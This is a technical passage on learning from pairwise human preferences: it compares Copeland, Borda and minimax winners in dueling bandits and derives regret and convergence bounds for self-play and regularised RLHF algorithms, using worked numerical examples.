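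The other algorithm, Copeland Confidence Bound, saves comparisons by not settling contests that can't affect the result. Its regret bound is of order (K² + (C + L)K log T)/Δ², where C is the number of Copeland winners and Δ is a larger gap that leaves out many irrelevant near-ties. In the search-ranker experiments, using the smallest gap instead would have raised the bound by a factor of tens of thousands on average. The K² term is a problem when there are many options. Zoghi and colleagues point out that for the 200 experiments that run at once on the search engine Bing, the number of rounds would have to exceed the age of the universe in nanoseconds before K log T became significant compared with K².

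*Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) adds a lower bound on the regret as T grows. The proof relies on the fact that an algorithm can name a winner only after establishing that one option has few losses and that every other option has at least as many.

Both upper bounds assume that no two options are exactly tied, and Saha and colleagues note that a Copeland winner can't be learned without some assumption about gaps. If a preference moves from 49.9% to 50.1%, one option gains a whole win and the other loses one. Confirming a preference of 50.1% with a one-in-a-million chance of error takes about seven million comparisons. Under Condorcet regret, mistaking such a rival for a* adds only 0.001 per round, so a learner can leave the question open, whereas Copeland regret counts a full win however narrow the margin.

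### Why Borda regret grows faster

Borda regret changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it needs no assumption about gaps. It still grows faster than regret against a Condorcet winner. Saha and colleagues allow preferences to change arbitrarily from round to round and prove that the best possible rate is K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

Their lower bound uses a problem in which every informative comparison incurs high regret. Half the options are good and half are bad. A good option beats a bad one with probability 0.9, and two options from the same half each win with probability 0.5. A good option therefore beats a random one with probability about 0.7, and a bad option does so with probability about 0.3. One good option, unknown to the learner, beats the bad ones with probability 0.9 + ε, which makes it the Borda winner.

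Two good options tie whether or not one of them is the winner, so comparing them doesn't help find it. The learner has to compare good options with bad ones instead, and each such comparison adds about 0.2 to the regret. Detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons per option, so searching among K options adds about K/ε². A learner that skips the search probably settles on the wrong option and incurs regret proportional to ε in each round, and to εT over T rounds. The two amounts of regret are equal when ε = (K/T)^(1/3), and both are then K^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

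This construction uses a fixed preference matrix, so the slower rate doesn't come from changing preferences. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) also proves a lower bound of order d^(2/3) · T^(2/3) for fixed preferences that depend on d features.

To match their lower bound, Saha and colleagues propose Dueling-EXP3, which draws both options from the same distribution. The algorithm shifts probability towards options with high estimated scores but still tries every option occasionally. Its expected regret is at most 6 · (K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With ten options, this bound guarantees an average regret of 0.01 only after about five billion rounds. Halving the guaranteed average regret takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many under a √T bound.

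If the Borda winner's score exceeds every other score by at least Δ, the regret is again logarithmic, at most of order (K/Δ²) · log T. This bound is larger than the K log T/Δ of an ordinary bandit problem by a factor of 1/Δ, for the same reason as before.

The slow rate applies only to regret during learning. Comparing random pairs gives unbiased estimates of all the Borda scores. With ten options, about 12,500 comparisons reduce the standard error of each score to 0.01. The error of the option returned at the end shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate as in the offline reward bound.

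### Duplicated options

Borda and Copeland scores both depend on which options are on the list, even if some are copies of others. Dudík and colleagues show this for Copeland with three options, a₁, a₂ and a₃, that always beat every option outside the three. Among themselves, they form a cycle in which a₁ always beats a₂, a₂ always beats a₃, and a₃ always beats a₁. If there are five other options, each of the three has six wins, so all three are Copeland winners.

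Now add a₀, an exact copy of a₁. It ties with a₁ and has the same results against everyone else. Because of the tie, there are several reasonable ways to count:

| | Wins | Wins and ties, including itself | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₀ and a₁** | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| **a₂** | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| **a₃** | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Option a₂ is no longer a winner under any of the three counts, and a₃ wins alone under two of them. Yet the learner has no new choice, and the judges' preferences between the original options haven't changed. The copy only adds a second opponent that a₃ beats and a₂ loses to. A minimax winner changes only in that it splits a₁'s one-third probability between the two copies.

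Duplicating an option can also change the Borda winner. If we add a copy of C, the Borda winner in the running example, B faces two opponents that it beats 70% of the time, so its Borda score rises to 0.60. C ties with its copy, so its score falls to 0.57. B becomes the Borda winner and the only Copeland winner.

Dudík and colleagues consider this a serious defect for learning policies, since a policy class may contain many identical policies. Exact copies also tie with each other, which violates the assumption behind the Copeland bounds.

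A Borda or Copeland winner always exists and is a single option, so a search company can deploy one ranker without randomising. It can also explain the choice simply: the Copeland winner beat the most other rankers, and the Borda winner won the most comparisons. Borda scores also have much of the convenience of a reward, since they rank all the options and their differences can be added and averaged. The search-ranker data showed little sign of trouble in practice, since the minimax winner gave positive probability to at least one Copeland winner in more than 99.9% of the matrices.

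The minimax winner doesn't always agree with the Copeland and Borda winners. Dudík and colleagues construct a matrix with five options in which one option is both the Copeland and the Borda winner but loses to another option 75% of the time. The minimax winner gives it zero probability.

A Borda or Copeland winner is a reasonable target for a short list of distinct rankers. It is harder to justify for a language model's responses, because many are near-copies of one another and there is no natural list to draw a random opponent from. Most possible strings of words are nonsense, so almost any sensible answer would beat them.

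## What an approximate minimax winner is

Copeland and Borda scores combine an option's results against a whole list of opponents, so the winner can change when the list does. A minimax winner has to hold its own against each opponent separately. A policy π* is a minimax winner if

ℓ(π*, π′) ≥ 0 for every competitor π′

This means that π* wins at least half of its comparisons with any competitor, counting a draw as half a win, so a policy that only ties with every competitor qualifies.

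### Why a minimax winner always exists

Suppose the first player in the preference game has to commit to a policy π and the opponent sees it. The opponent can simply copy π. By skew-symmetry a policy always ties with itself, so the first player can't secure more than 0:

max over π of min over π′ of ℓ(π, π′) ≤ 0

If the opponent commits first, the first player can do the copying and is sure of at least 0:

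min over π′ of max over π of ℓ(π, π′) ≥ 0

The two left-hand sides are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem, so both are 0. The policy that attains the maximum in the first line therefore has a worst payoff of 0, so it is a minimax winner.

The theorem holds only if the players may use mixtures, since each response in the running example loses to another. For a finite list of responses or policies, allowing every probability distribution over the list is enough. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cover infinite classes with a later minimax theorem by Sion. They assume that the class is compact, a technical condition that ensures the best policy is in the class, and convex, which means any average of policies in the class is also in the class. Convexity also lets them replace a mixture of policies with a single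 policy that produces each response with its average probability under the mixture.

The policies that a neural network of fixed size can represent don't usually form a convex class, so a developer may have to store several networks and pick one at random each time a prompt arrives. In the running example, if the developer drew a response only once, at the start, and got A, an opponent who always answered C would win 90% of comparisons from then on.

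The proof doesn't use a reward, and it doesn't assume that preferences are transitive or that one response is best. The proof also holds when individual judges have circular preferences.

If the competitor class contains every randomised policy, a minimax winner can be built one prompt at a time, so that it beats or ties every competitor on each prompt. If the class is smaller, the inequality holds only on average over prompts, and the winner may lose most comparisons on some prompts.

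### Solving the running example

Judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.7 and C to A with probability 0.9. Let w_A, w_B and w_C be the probabilities with which a policy gives the three responses. Its payoffs are:

- against A: 0.8 · w_C − 0.2 · w_B
- against B: 0.2 · w_A − 0.4 · w_C
- against C: 0.4 · w_B − 0.8 · w_A

A minimax winner needs all three to be at least 0. The first condition gives w_B ≤ 4w_C, the second gives 4w_C ≤ 2w_A, and the third gives 2w_A ≤ w_B. The chain starts and ends with w_B, so all the inequalities must be equalities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the only solution is

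w_A = 2/7, w_B = 4/7, w_C = 1/7

All three payoffs are then exactly 0, so each response ties with the mixture. For example, C wins 90% of the time against A, 30% against B and 50% against itself, which averages to 50% with these weights.

C gets the least weight, even though it is the Borda winner and has the highest reward in the Bradley–Terry fit. In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is 0.4 between B and C, 0.8 between C and A, and 0.2 between A and B, so A, B and C get weights in the ratio 2 : 4 : 1. Because C beats A by a wide margin, any policy that often answers A can lose badly to C. The best defense is to answer B, which beats C. C is in the mixture only to counter A, and A beats B by so little that a small weight on C is enough.

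The weights depend on the sizes of the margins as well as their directions. If judges preferred C to A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the cycle would have the same direction, but the weights of A, B and C would become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) treats this sensitivity as a problem when the mix of people is uncertain, and proposes optimising a worst-case guarantee over a set of plausible mixes.

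For longer lists, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that linear programming finds an exact minimax winner in time polynomial in the size of the preference matrix. This mixture usually gives positive probability to an odd number of responses. Each response it uses must tie with it, since the mixture beats or ties every response and its average result against itself is 0. If the mixture uses k responses, these ties give k equations for their weights. Skew-symmetry guarantees a non-zero solution when k is odd, but when k is even, one exists only by coincidence. This is why the minimax winners among the search rankers of Dudík and colleagues mostly used one or three rankers and occasionally five.

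### When one response is best

If there is a Condorcet winner a*, a response that beats every other response, then the policy that always gives a* is the only minimax winner. This is because it beats every other policy on average. It ties when the other policy also gives a* and has a positive margin the rest of the time. The size of the margins makes no difference, so a response that beats every rival 50.1% of the time gets all the probability.

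Ties can produce more than one minimax winner. If two responses tie with each other and beat all the rest, any mixture of the two is a minimax winner. Such cases are rare. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) notes that the winner is unique whenever an odd number of voters each submit a ranking, and that any set of rankings with several winners is arbitrarily close to one with a single winner.

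Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward wins at least half the time against every other response to the same prompt. A policy that always gives the highest-reward response is therefore a minimax winner. The same is true for other increasing link functions, including unknown ones, because a response with a higher reward still wins at least half the time.

It does require the policy class to contain this policy. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that maximising reward may disagree with optimising preferences even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. This can happen when the policy class is restricted. Suppose the class consists of two policies and their mixtures, and the first policy, as in the earlier example, is slightly better on 98% of prompts and much worse on the rest. The first may then win most of their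 comparisons while the second has the higher average reward. In that case, the first is the minimax winner of this class and the second is the reward maximiser.

### One idea with several names

According to Brandl and colleagues, Germain Kreweras first considered the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed it in 1984 and studied it in more detail. Both wanted a way to choose among candidates when majority preferences form a cycle. Social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery. Brandl and colleagues list later rediscoveries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists.

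Given some basic conditions such as continuity, maximal lotteries are provably the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies two consistency requirements. If two electorates would each accept the same lottery, the combined electorate must accept it too. And if several candidates are variants of one another, adding another variant must not change the probabilities of candidates outside that group. No rule without lotteries satisfies both requirements.

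In 2015, Dudík and colleagues presented the von Neumann winner as a new solution concept for dueling bandits. Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They look for a policy that is preferred to any alternative, and describe it as the Nash equilibrium of the preference game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Swamy and colleagues use the name minimax winner for the von Neumann winner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also treats "Nash equilibrium" and "von Neumann winner" as names for the same goal, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes learning a Nash policy as the maximal-lottery idea applied to policies.

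These names all denote the same policy if the payoffs and the competitor class are the same, but some authors change the payoffs. Kreweras counted only which response wins each majority comparison and ignored the margin, so in the running example his version gives each response a probability of 1/3. The algorithm of Munos and colleagues finds the equilibrium of a regularised game, in which each player also incurs a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so its solution is generally a different policy.

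In voting theory, "minimax" can also mean the Simpson–Kramer rule, which picks the single candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. In the running example, that is B, which loses to A by 0.2.

A maximal lottery guarantees at least an even result, on average, against each opponent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which recommends maximal lotteries for aligning language models, describes them as essentially maximising the chance of selecting an alternative that would beat every other in a majority comparison. This description is accurate only if there is a Condorcet winner. In a cycle, no alternative beats all the others, so the chance is zero for every lottery.

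### The worst-case losing margin

A learning algorithm sees only a finite sample of comparisons, so it can't be expected to find a minimax winner exactly. The worst-case losing margin measures how far a policy π is from being one:

g(π) = max over π′ of ℓ(π′, π)

If π is in the competitor class, g(π) is never negative, because π ties with itself. It is zero exactly when π is a minimax winner. The maximum also ranges over randomised competitors, but with one prompt it is enough to check single responses, because a mixture's margin over π is an average of its responses' margins.

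For the running example, the margins are:

| Policy | A's margin over it | B's margin over it | C's margin over it | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Always B** | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Always C** | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Each with probability 1/3** | −0.2 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| **Minimax winner (2/7, 4/7, 1/7)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always answering C, the Borda winner, has twice the losing margin of always answering B.

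Mixing a policy with a minimax winner reduces g in proportion. Suppose a policy answers B half the time and draws its answer from the minimax winner the other half. No opponent has an advantage against the minimax winner, so g falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Overall, this policy gives A with probability 1/7, B with probability 11/14 and C with probability 1/14. Its strongest opponent is A, which wins 55% of their comparisons.

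### What ε means in different papers

An ε-approximate minimax winner is a policy whose distance from winning is at most ε, but papers measure this distance on different scales. Dudík and colleagues require g ≤ ε, so the policy wins at least a fraction 1/2 − ε/2 of comparisons with any competitor.

Other papers bound the duality gap, which equals 2g(π). If the gap is at most ε, then g(π) ≤ ε/2 and the policy wins at least 1/2 − ε/4 of comparisons.

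Munos and colleagues define the game using the probability of winning itself, so a tie is worth 1/2 rather than 0. If ε is the largest allowed shortfall on this scale, the policy wins at least 1/2 − ε of comparisons, and g can be as large as 2ε.

For ε = 0.1, the three conventions give:

| What is at most 0.1 | Largest possible g | The policy wins at least | A competitor wins at most |
|---|---|---|---|
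| **Duality gap, with payoffs from −1 to 1** | 0.05 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| **Losing margin, as in Dudík and colleagues** | 0.1 | 45% | 55% |
| **Shortfall in the probability of winning** | 0.2 | 40% | 60% |

The half-and-half policy above, with g = 0.1, has a duality gap of 0.2, a losing margin of 0.1 and a shortfall in win probability of 0.05. It meets the second and third conditions in the table but not the first.

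The duality gap also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If the payoffs are probabilities of winning, the best payoff against π is (1 + g)/2 and the worst payoff of π is (1 − g)/2, so the gap is g, half of what it is when payoffs run from −1 to 1.

These factors matter when comparing how much data two algorithms need. In the batch algorithms of Dudík and colleagues, the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε². Since g differs by a factor of four between the first and last rows of the table, an algorithm with this scaling needs 16 times as many comparisons to guarantee a duality gap of 0.1 as to guarantee a shortfall of 0.1 in win probability.

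## How self-play turns a regret bound into an approximate minimax winner

Anyone who knows the whole preference function can find a minimax winner by linear programming. A learner that has to discover people's preferences through comparisons can instead use self-play, comparing responses from its current policy with each other and shifting probability towards the ones that win. The proof that this works starts from a regret bound whose comparator can be defined without a reward.

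### The derivation

Let π_t be the learner's policy in round t. The payoff of any policy π in that round is ℓ(π, π_t), its margin over the learner's own current policy. The learner's payoff is ℓ(π_t, π_t), which is zero by skew-symmetry. Its regret against the best fixed competitor is therefore

R_T = max over π′ of sum over t of [ℓ(π′, π_t) − ℓ(π_t, π_t)] = max over π′ of sum over t of ℓ(π′, π_t)

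Now let π̄ be the average policy, which again picks one of the T policies at random for each prompt. A competitor's margin over π̄ is the average of its margins over the T policies, so the sum on the right equals T · ℓ(π′, π̄). Dividing by T gives

g(π̄) = R_T / T

An algorithm whose regret is at most c√T therefore produces an average policy with a worst-case losing margin of at most c/√T.

Skew-symmetry removes the learner's own payoff from the first line. The averaging step relies on linearity, which means that the margin over a mixture is the average of the margins. It would fail if a policy gained one point for each majority win and lost one for each majority loss, whatever the margin. In the running example, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 90%. C wins against A and loses to B, so its average score would be zero, but it beats an equal mixture of A and B by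 0.2 and would score one point against that mixture.

The result is useful only if R_T grows more slowly than T. It does not in the most obvious form of self-play, where the learner always switches to the response that does best against its current policy. The learner then cycles from A to C to B and back to A. In each cycle, a competitor that always answers C wins once by 0.8, ties once and loses once by 0.4, so the regret grows by 0.4 every three rounds. After any number of complete cycles, the average policy gives each response a third of the time and has a losing margin of 0.133.

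A no-regret algorithm keeps its regret growing more slowly than T for every sequence of payoffs, even if the payoffs react to its earlier choices. Self-play needs this strong property because the learner changes the payoffs whenever it changes its policy. Hedge is a standard example. It multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on how well the response did:

π_{t+1}(a) is proportional to π_t(a) · exp(α · ℓ(a, π_t))

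The step size α controls how fast the policy changes. With K responses and a suitable α, the regret of Hedge over T rounds is at most √(2T ln K). For the three responses of the running example, 220 rounds are enough to bring the losing margin down to 0.1, and 22,000 are enough to bring it down to 0.01. These figures assume the learner knows each response's exact margin over its current policy.

The comparator in R_T is the fixed policy that would have gained the most against the learner's T policies. It need not be good in any other sense. If the learner plays the minimax winner of the running example in every round, A, B and C all tie with it and the regret is zero, even though each of the three loses to another. Low regret of this kind therefore implies only that no fixed policy could have beaten the learner's average behaviour by much, and it can occur when no best decision exists.

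### Two learners sparring

Dudík and colleagues develop an earlier proposal called sparring, in which two copies of a no-regret algorithm play each other. They use Exp4.P, an algorithm for problems where the learner observes only the reward of the action it takes. Exp4.P keeps a weight for every policy in a class Π. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total reward over T rounds is within 12√(KT ln(|Π|/δ)) of what the best policy in Π would have earned, even if an adversary sets the rewards.

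Each round has four steps:

1. Both copies see the context x_t.
2. The row copy chooses a response a_t and the column copy chooses b_t, without seeing each other's choice.
3. A judge compares the two responses. The winning copy receives a reward of 1 and the losing copy receives −1.
4. Both copies update their weights.

The regret is the largest total, over policies π in Π, of π's average margin over the two chosen responses. For any fixed π, the row copy's guarantee ensures that its winnings are at least what π would have won against the column copy's responses, minus an error term. The column copy has the same guarantee against the row copy's responses. When we add the two inequalities, the winnings cancel because one copy gains exactly what the other loses, leaving a bound on π's combined margin over both copies. Halving this bound gives the regret bound. The full proof also accounts for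 the difference between the judges' actual choices and the probabilities of those choices.

The resulting regret is at most of order √(KT ln(|Π|/δ)), even when an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. For example, with K = 10 responses, |Π| = 1,000,000 policies and δ = 0.05, an average regret of 0.1 requires about 2.6 million comparisons, if we use the constant 12 from Exp4.P and ignore the smaller sampling error.

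To obtain a single randomised policy, Dudík and colleagues run the algorithm for m rounds and average the row copy's distributions over policies. This average is an ε-approximate minimax winner, with ε of order √(K ln(|Π|/δ)/m). The guarantee holds for any mix of contexts and any pattern of preference cycles.

The algorithm stores and updates a weight for every policy, which takes too much computation for a realistic class. Dudík and colleagues give two other algorithms that first compare random pairs of responses and then solve the preference game estimated from those comparisons. Both use an ordinary classification algorithm to search the policy class. One of them, SparringFPL, again has two players, and in each step each player adds random noise to its accumulated payoffs and picks the policy with the highest total. The theorem's bound on the number of searches is of order (K⁶/ε⁴) · ln(|Π|/δ).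 With ten responses and ε = 0.1, K⁶/ε⁴ alone is ten billion. Exploring before exploiting also raises the regret during learning from order √T to order T^(2/3).

### One learner is enough

Swamy and colleagues show that the second copy is unnecessary. If two identical copies start with the same policy, then by skew-symmetry every response has the same payoff for both, so they make the same update and, by induction, have the same policy in every round. If the algorithm is randomised, the copies can share their random numbers. One copy can therefore play against itself, and the average of its policies has a duality gap of at most 2R_T/T, which is the same guarantee as g ≤ R_T/T.

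The method, called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), works for tasks that take several steps, such as controlling a robot. If an attempt takes H steps with K possible actions at each, the version of SPO based on Hedge has a duality gap of at most 8H√(ln K / T). For a language model that gives a whole response at once, H is 1. If the learner sees only one comparison per round, a modified version still reaches a rate of 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

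Self-play can also be faster when there is a clear winner. Suppose one policy beats every other by more than Δ, and no margin between the others exceeds Δ. The losing margin of SPO's average policy then falls at a rate of |Π|/(ΔT), up to a logarithmic factor. The learner doesn't need to know in advance that such a winner exists.

The practical version of SPO replaces the reward model in a standard reinforcement-learning pipeline:

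1. The current policy makes an attempt at the task.
2. A judge or preference model compares the attempt with a queue of recent attempts, typically 10 to 100.
3. The share of comparisons that the attempt wins becomes its reward, which the algorithm spreads evenly over the steps.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy, and the new attempt replaces the oldest one in the queue.

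Responses to different prompts aren't comparable, so a language model would instead have to generate at least two responses to each prompt and compare those.

Swamy and colleagues used simulated preferences to compare SPO with a baseline. The baseline used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, but with a reward model that it kept updating with new comparisons. In the simplest test, three groups of judges each had a consistent ranking of three options, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly for a range of group sizes. The baseline typically settled on a single option, far from the minimax winner.

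On simulated robots whose preferences came from a known reward, SPO matched or outperformed the baseline. When the experimenters flipped some labels at random, SPO did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which averages out some of the noise. In another task, the goal was to earn as much reward as possible in the first three quarters of an attempt, with a limit on the last quarter. SPO consistently learned to change its behaviour partway through, while the baseline often failed to. These experiments didn't include language models or human judges, so they show that the method can handle cycles but not how well it works on real preference data.

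### Three meanings of regret

In the theorems so far, "regret" means a shortfall against a comparator, but the comparator differs between theorems. Saha and Krishnamurthy add best-response regret, which allows a new comparator in every round.

| Regret | Comparator | If the average regret is close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Against the best policy | The policy with the highest reward | The learner's policies have almost the highest reward on average |
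| Against the best fixed competitor | The one policy that would have gained most over all rounds | The average policy is an approximate minimax winner |
| Best-response | The strongest opponent in each round, given the context and the learner's policy | The learner's policy is an approximate minimax winner in most rounds |

With a single context, the best-response regret is the sum of the losing margins g(π_t). In the cycle from A to C to B, the losing margins are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the best-response regret averages 0.467 per round. The regret against the best fixed competitor averages 0.133, because no single response beats all three policies.

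The opponent in best-response regret knows the learner's probabilities but not the response the learner draws. If it knew the draw too, low regret would be impossible. In the running example, whichever two responses the learner draws, some opponent beats them by at least 0.2 on average.

Low best-response regret also requires realisability, the assumption that the learner's class of candidate preference functions contains the true one. Saha and Krishnamurthy state that without it, best-response regret can't grow more slowly than T, although regret against a fixed class of policies still can grow more slowly. A competitor from a fixed class must use one rule for all contexts, whereas a best response can exploit whatever the learner gets wrong in each context. If every context is new and preferences in one context don't help predict those in the next, the learner can't prepare for such an opponent.

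Their algorithm uses realisability to avoid storing a weight for every policy. In each round, a regression method predicts the margin between every pair of responses. The algorithm then chooses probabilities p that satisfy, for every response i,

predicted margin of i over p + 2/(γ · p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ

The first term limits how much any response is predicted to beat p. The second becomes large when p(i) is small, so the algorithm keeps trying every response occasionally. The parameter γ sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm draws both responses for the comparison from p. The best-response regret is at most √(5KT · Reg), where Reg bounds the extra squared error of the regression method's predictions. For a finite class of candidate preference functions ℱ, this regret bound is of order √(KT log|ℱ|).

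Best-response regret is at least as large as regret against any fixed policy, up to a sampling error, so a bound on it also gives the kind of bound that sparring achieves. This approach requires far less computation than sparring, but its bound, unlike sparring's, does not hold for arbitrary preferences.

### Why the last policy can fail

The self-play guarantee covers π̄, not the final policy π_T. In the running example, Hedge never settles down, and a short calculation shows why. Let w be the minimax winner, and measure its distance from π_t by the KL divergence D(w, π_t), the average of log(w(a)/π_t(a)) with a drawn from w. One step of Hedge changes this distance by

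D(w, π_{t+1}) − D(w, π_t) = log( sum over a of π_t(a) · exp(α · ℓ(a, π_t)) ) − α · ℓ(w, π_t)

The last term is zero because every response ties with w. The logarithm is positive unless π_t already equals w, because the average payoff under π_t is ℓ(π_t, π_t) = 0 and the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average. So every step moves the policy further from the minimax winner. A smaller step size slows this drift but can't reverse it.

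With very small steps, the policy follows an almost closed loop. If it starts with equal probabilities, the probability of A swings between about 10% and 55%, and the losing margin between about 0.04 and 0.30. C becomes more common while A is common, then B becomes more common because it beats C, and so on. The average around the loop is the minimax winner, with probabilities of 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. But a developer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a policy that loses 65% of comparisons to a competitor that always answers C.

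The same thing happened in one of the SPO experiments. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with cyclic preferences over directions, in which each direction lost to the one just ahead of it. Judges also preferred the robot to finish further from the centre. During training, the robot's final position kept circling the centre. Its behaviour over the whole run matched the expected minimax winner, but at any one time it favoured a particular direction.

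Returning the average policy would mean storing thousands of networks, so the practical version of SPO returns the single policy that does best on validation data. The theorem about averages doesn't cover that policy.

### A penalty that stops the cycling

One remedy is to play the regularised game, with its penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. The first player's payoff is

V(π, π′) = ℓ(π, π′) − β · D_KL(π) + β · D_KL(π′)

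where D_KL(π) is the KL divergence of π from π_ref and β is the weight of the penalty. The game is still skew-symmetric, so its value is still zero. It has exactly one equilibrium policy, π*_β, whose probabilities satisfy

π*_β(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(ℓ(a, π*_β)/β)

To adapt Hedge, subtract β · log(π_t(a)/π_ref(a)) from the payoff of each response. When the step size α is small, the calculation above then gives

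change in D(π*_β, π_t) ≈ −αβ · [D(π*_β, π_t) + D(π_t, π*_β)]

The distance now shrinks by at least a fraction αβ in each step, so the last policy approaches the equilibrium and averaging is unnecessary. Munos and colleagues use a regularised game for this reason and prove that the last policy of their algorithm converges. A smaller β makes convergence slower, and at β = 0 the calculation again gives the closed loop.

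In the running example, if β is 0.2 and the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium policy gives them about 20%, 52% and 28% of the time. B still beats the equilibrium policy by 0.07, so that policy isn't a minimax winner of the original game.

### Faster rates

The penalty also reduces the number of comparisons that a learner needs. If the learner estimates the preference function from n comparisons and plays the equilibrium of the estimated regularised game, the estimate typically has an error of order 1/√n. Without the penalty, the loss in payoff would normally be about as large. But the penalty makes the payoff curve smoothly around its maximum, so a small deviation from the best policy lowers the payoff in proportion to the square of the deviation, and the loss is of order 1/n. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives a total loss of order log T instead of √T.

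*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) assumes that the true preference function belongs to a known class. Its algorithm explores by choosing the second response where its estimate is most uncertain. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, that analysis implies that regret is of order √T online and that the offline setting needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons.

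*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* keeps the assumption about the class but removes the deliberate exploration. In each round, the first response comes from the current policy and the second from the reference policy. The algorithm fits a preference function to all the labels by maximum likelihood, and the next policy is the exact equilibrium of the fitted game. Its regret, the sum of the regularised losing margins over all rounds, is at most of order

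e^(2/β) · d · log(NT/δ)

when preferences run from −1 to 1. Here N is the number of candidate preference functions and d, the Eluder dimension, measures how often new comparisons can still be surprising. Offline, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons, given suitable coverage of the responses.

With β = 0.05, the exponential factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. If we ignore all other constants, this bound becomes smaller than √T only after more than 10³⁸ rounds. In the simulations, which used six responses and a penalty equivalent to β = 2, greedy sampling learned about as fast as algorithms that explore deliberately, but its total regret was slightly higher. With such a strong penalty, no response can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely under the equilibrium as under the reference policy, so the simulations don't show what happens when the policy can move far from the reference.

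Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential factor by assuming more about preferences. They describe each response by a vector φ of d known features and set

P(a ≻ b) = μ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b))

where μ is a known link function and Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix. This model allows cycles. To represent the running example, give each of the three responses its own feature, let μ(z) = 1/2 + z, and fill Θ with half of each margin. Lee and colleagues also assume that some exploration policy produces responses with diverse features, so that the learner can estimate every part of Θ.

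Under these assumptions, greedy sampling has a regret of order (1/β) · d⁴ · (log T)², up to smaller factors. For β = 0.05, the penalty now contributes a factor of 20 instead of 10¹⁷, but d⁴ is 100 million for 100 features. A second algorithm explores for a fixed number of rounds, estimates Θ and then plays the resulting equilibrium. Its regret is of order √(rT/β), where the rank of Θ is at most 2r. This bound grows faster with T but doesn't grow with the number of features, so the algorithm suits problems in which a few combinations of many features explain people's preferences.

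These results count comparisons, not computation, since each algorithm assumes that it can find the equilibrium of an estimated game. Self-play can do this part of the work. If the payoffs are known exactly, it can also be much faster than Hedge without a penalty. Optimistic mirror descent uses the latest payoffs to predict the next ones. In its Hedge form, it replaces ℓ(a, π_t) in the update with 2ℓ(a, π_t) − ℓ(a, π_{t−1}). A standard analysis gives

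R_T ≤ (ln K)/α + α · (sum of squared changes in payoffs) − (1/(4α)) · (sum of squared changes in policy)

In self-play, payoffs can't change by more than the policy does, so with α = 1/2 the last two terms cancel, apart from a small contribution from the first round. The regret stays below a constant, and the average policy's losing margin falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T. With 1,000 responses, reaching a margin of 0.01 takes about 1,400 rounds, compared with about 138,000 under the bound for Hedge. Swamy and colleagues also point to optimistic mirror descent as a way to make the last policy converge. But the 1/T rate relies on exact payoffs, and noisy comparisons bring back an error that shrinks only like one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

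| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* | Known class of preference functions, deliberate exploration | Regularised regret of order √T |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Known class of preference functions | Regularised regret of order e^(2/β) · log T |
| Lee and colleagues, greedy sampling | Bilinear preferences, diverse features | Regularised regret of order d⁴ · (log T)²/β |
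| Lee and colleagues, explore then commit | Bilinear preferences of low rank, diverse features | Regularised regret of order √(rT/β) |
| Optimistic mirror descent | Exactly known payoffs, no penalty needed | Losing margin of order (ln K)/T for the average policy |

### What the regularised guarantee leaves open

Suppose a policy π has a worst-case losing margin of g in the regularised game. For any competitor π′, this means that

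ℓ(π′, π) ≤ g + β · D_KL(π′) − β · D_KL(π) ≤ g + β · D_KL(π′)

The competitor may therefore still beat π by up to g plus β times its own divergence from the reference policy. A competitor that always gives a response the reference policy gives once in 22,000 times has a divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If β is 0.05, the second term is then 0.5, and the bound allows this competitor to win 75% of comparisons even if g = 0.

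Large losses of this kind can occur at the exact equilibrium. Suppose there are two responses, and judges prefer the better one 70% of the time. The reference policy gives the better response once in 22,000 times. With β = 0.05, the equilibrium policy gives it only 12% of the time, because the penalty outweighs its advantage. A policy that always gives the better response wins about 68% of comparisons against the equilibrium policy. The preferences contain no cycle, and more data wouldn't change the result because there is no estimation error.

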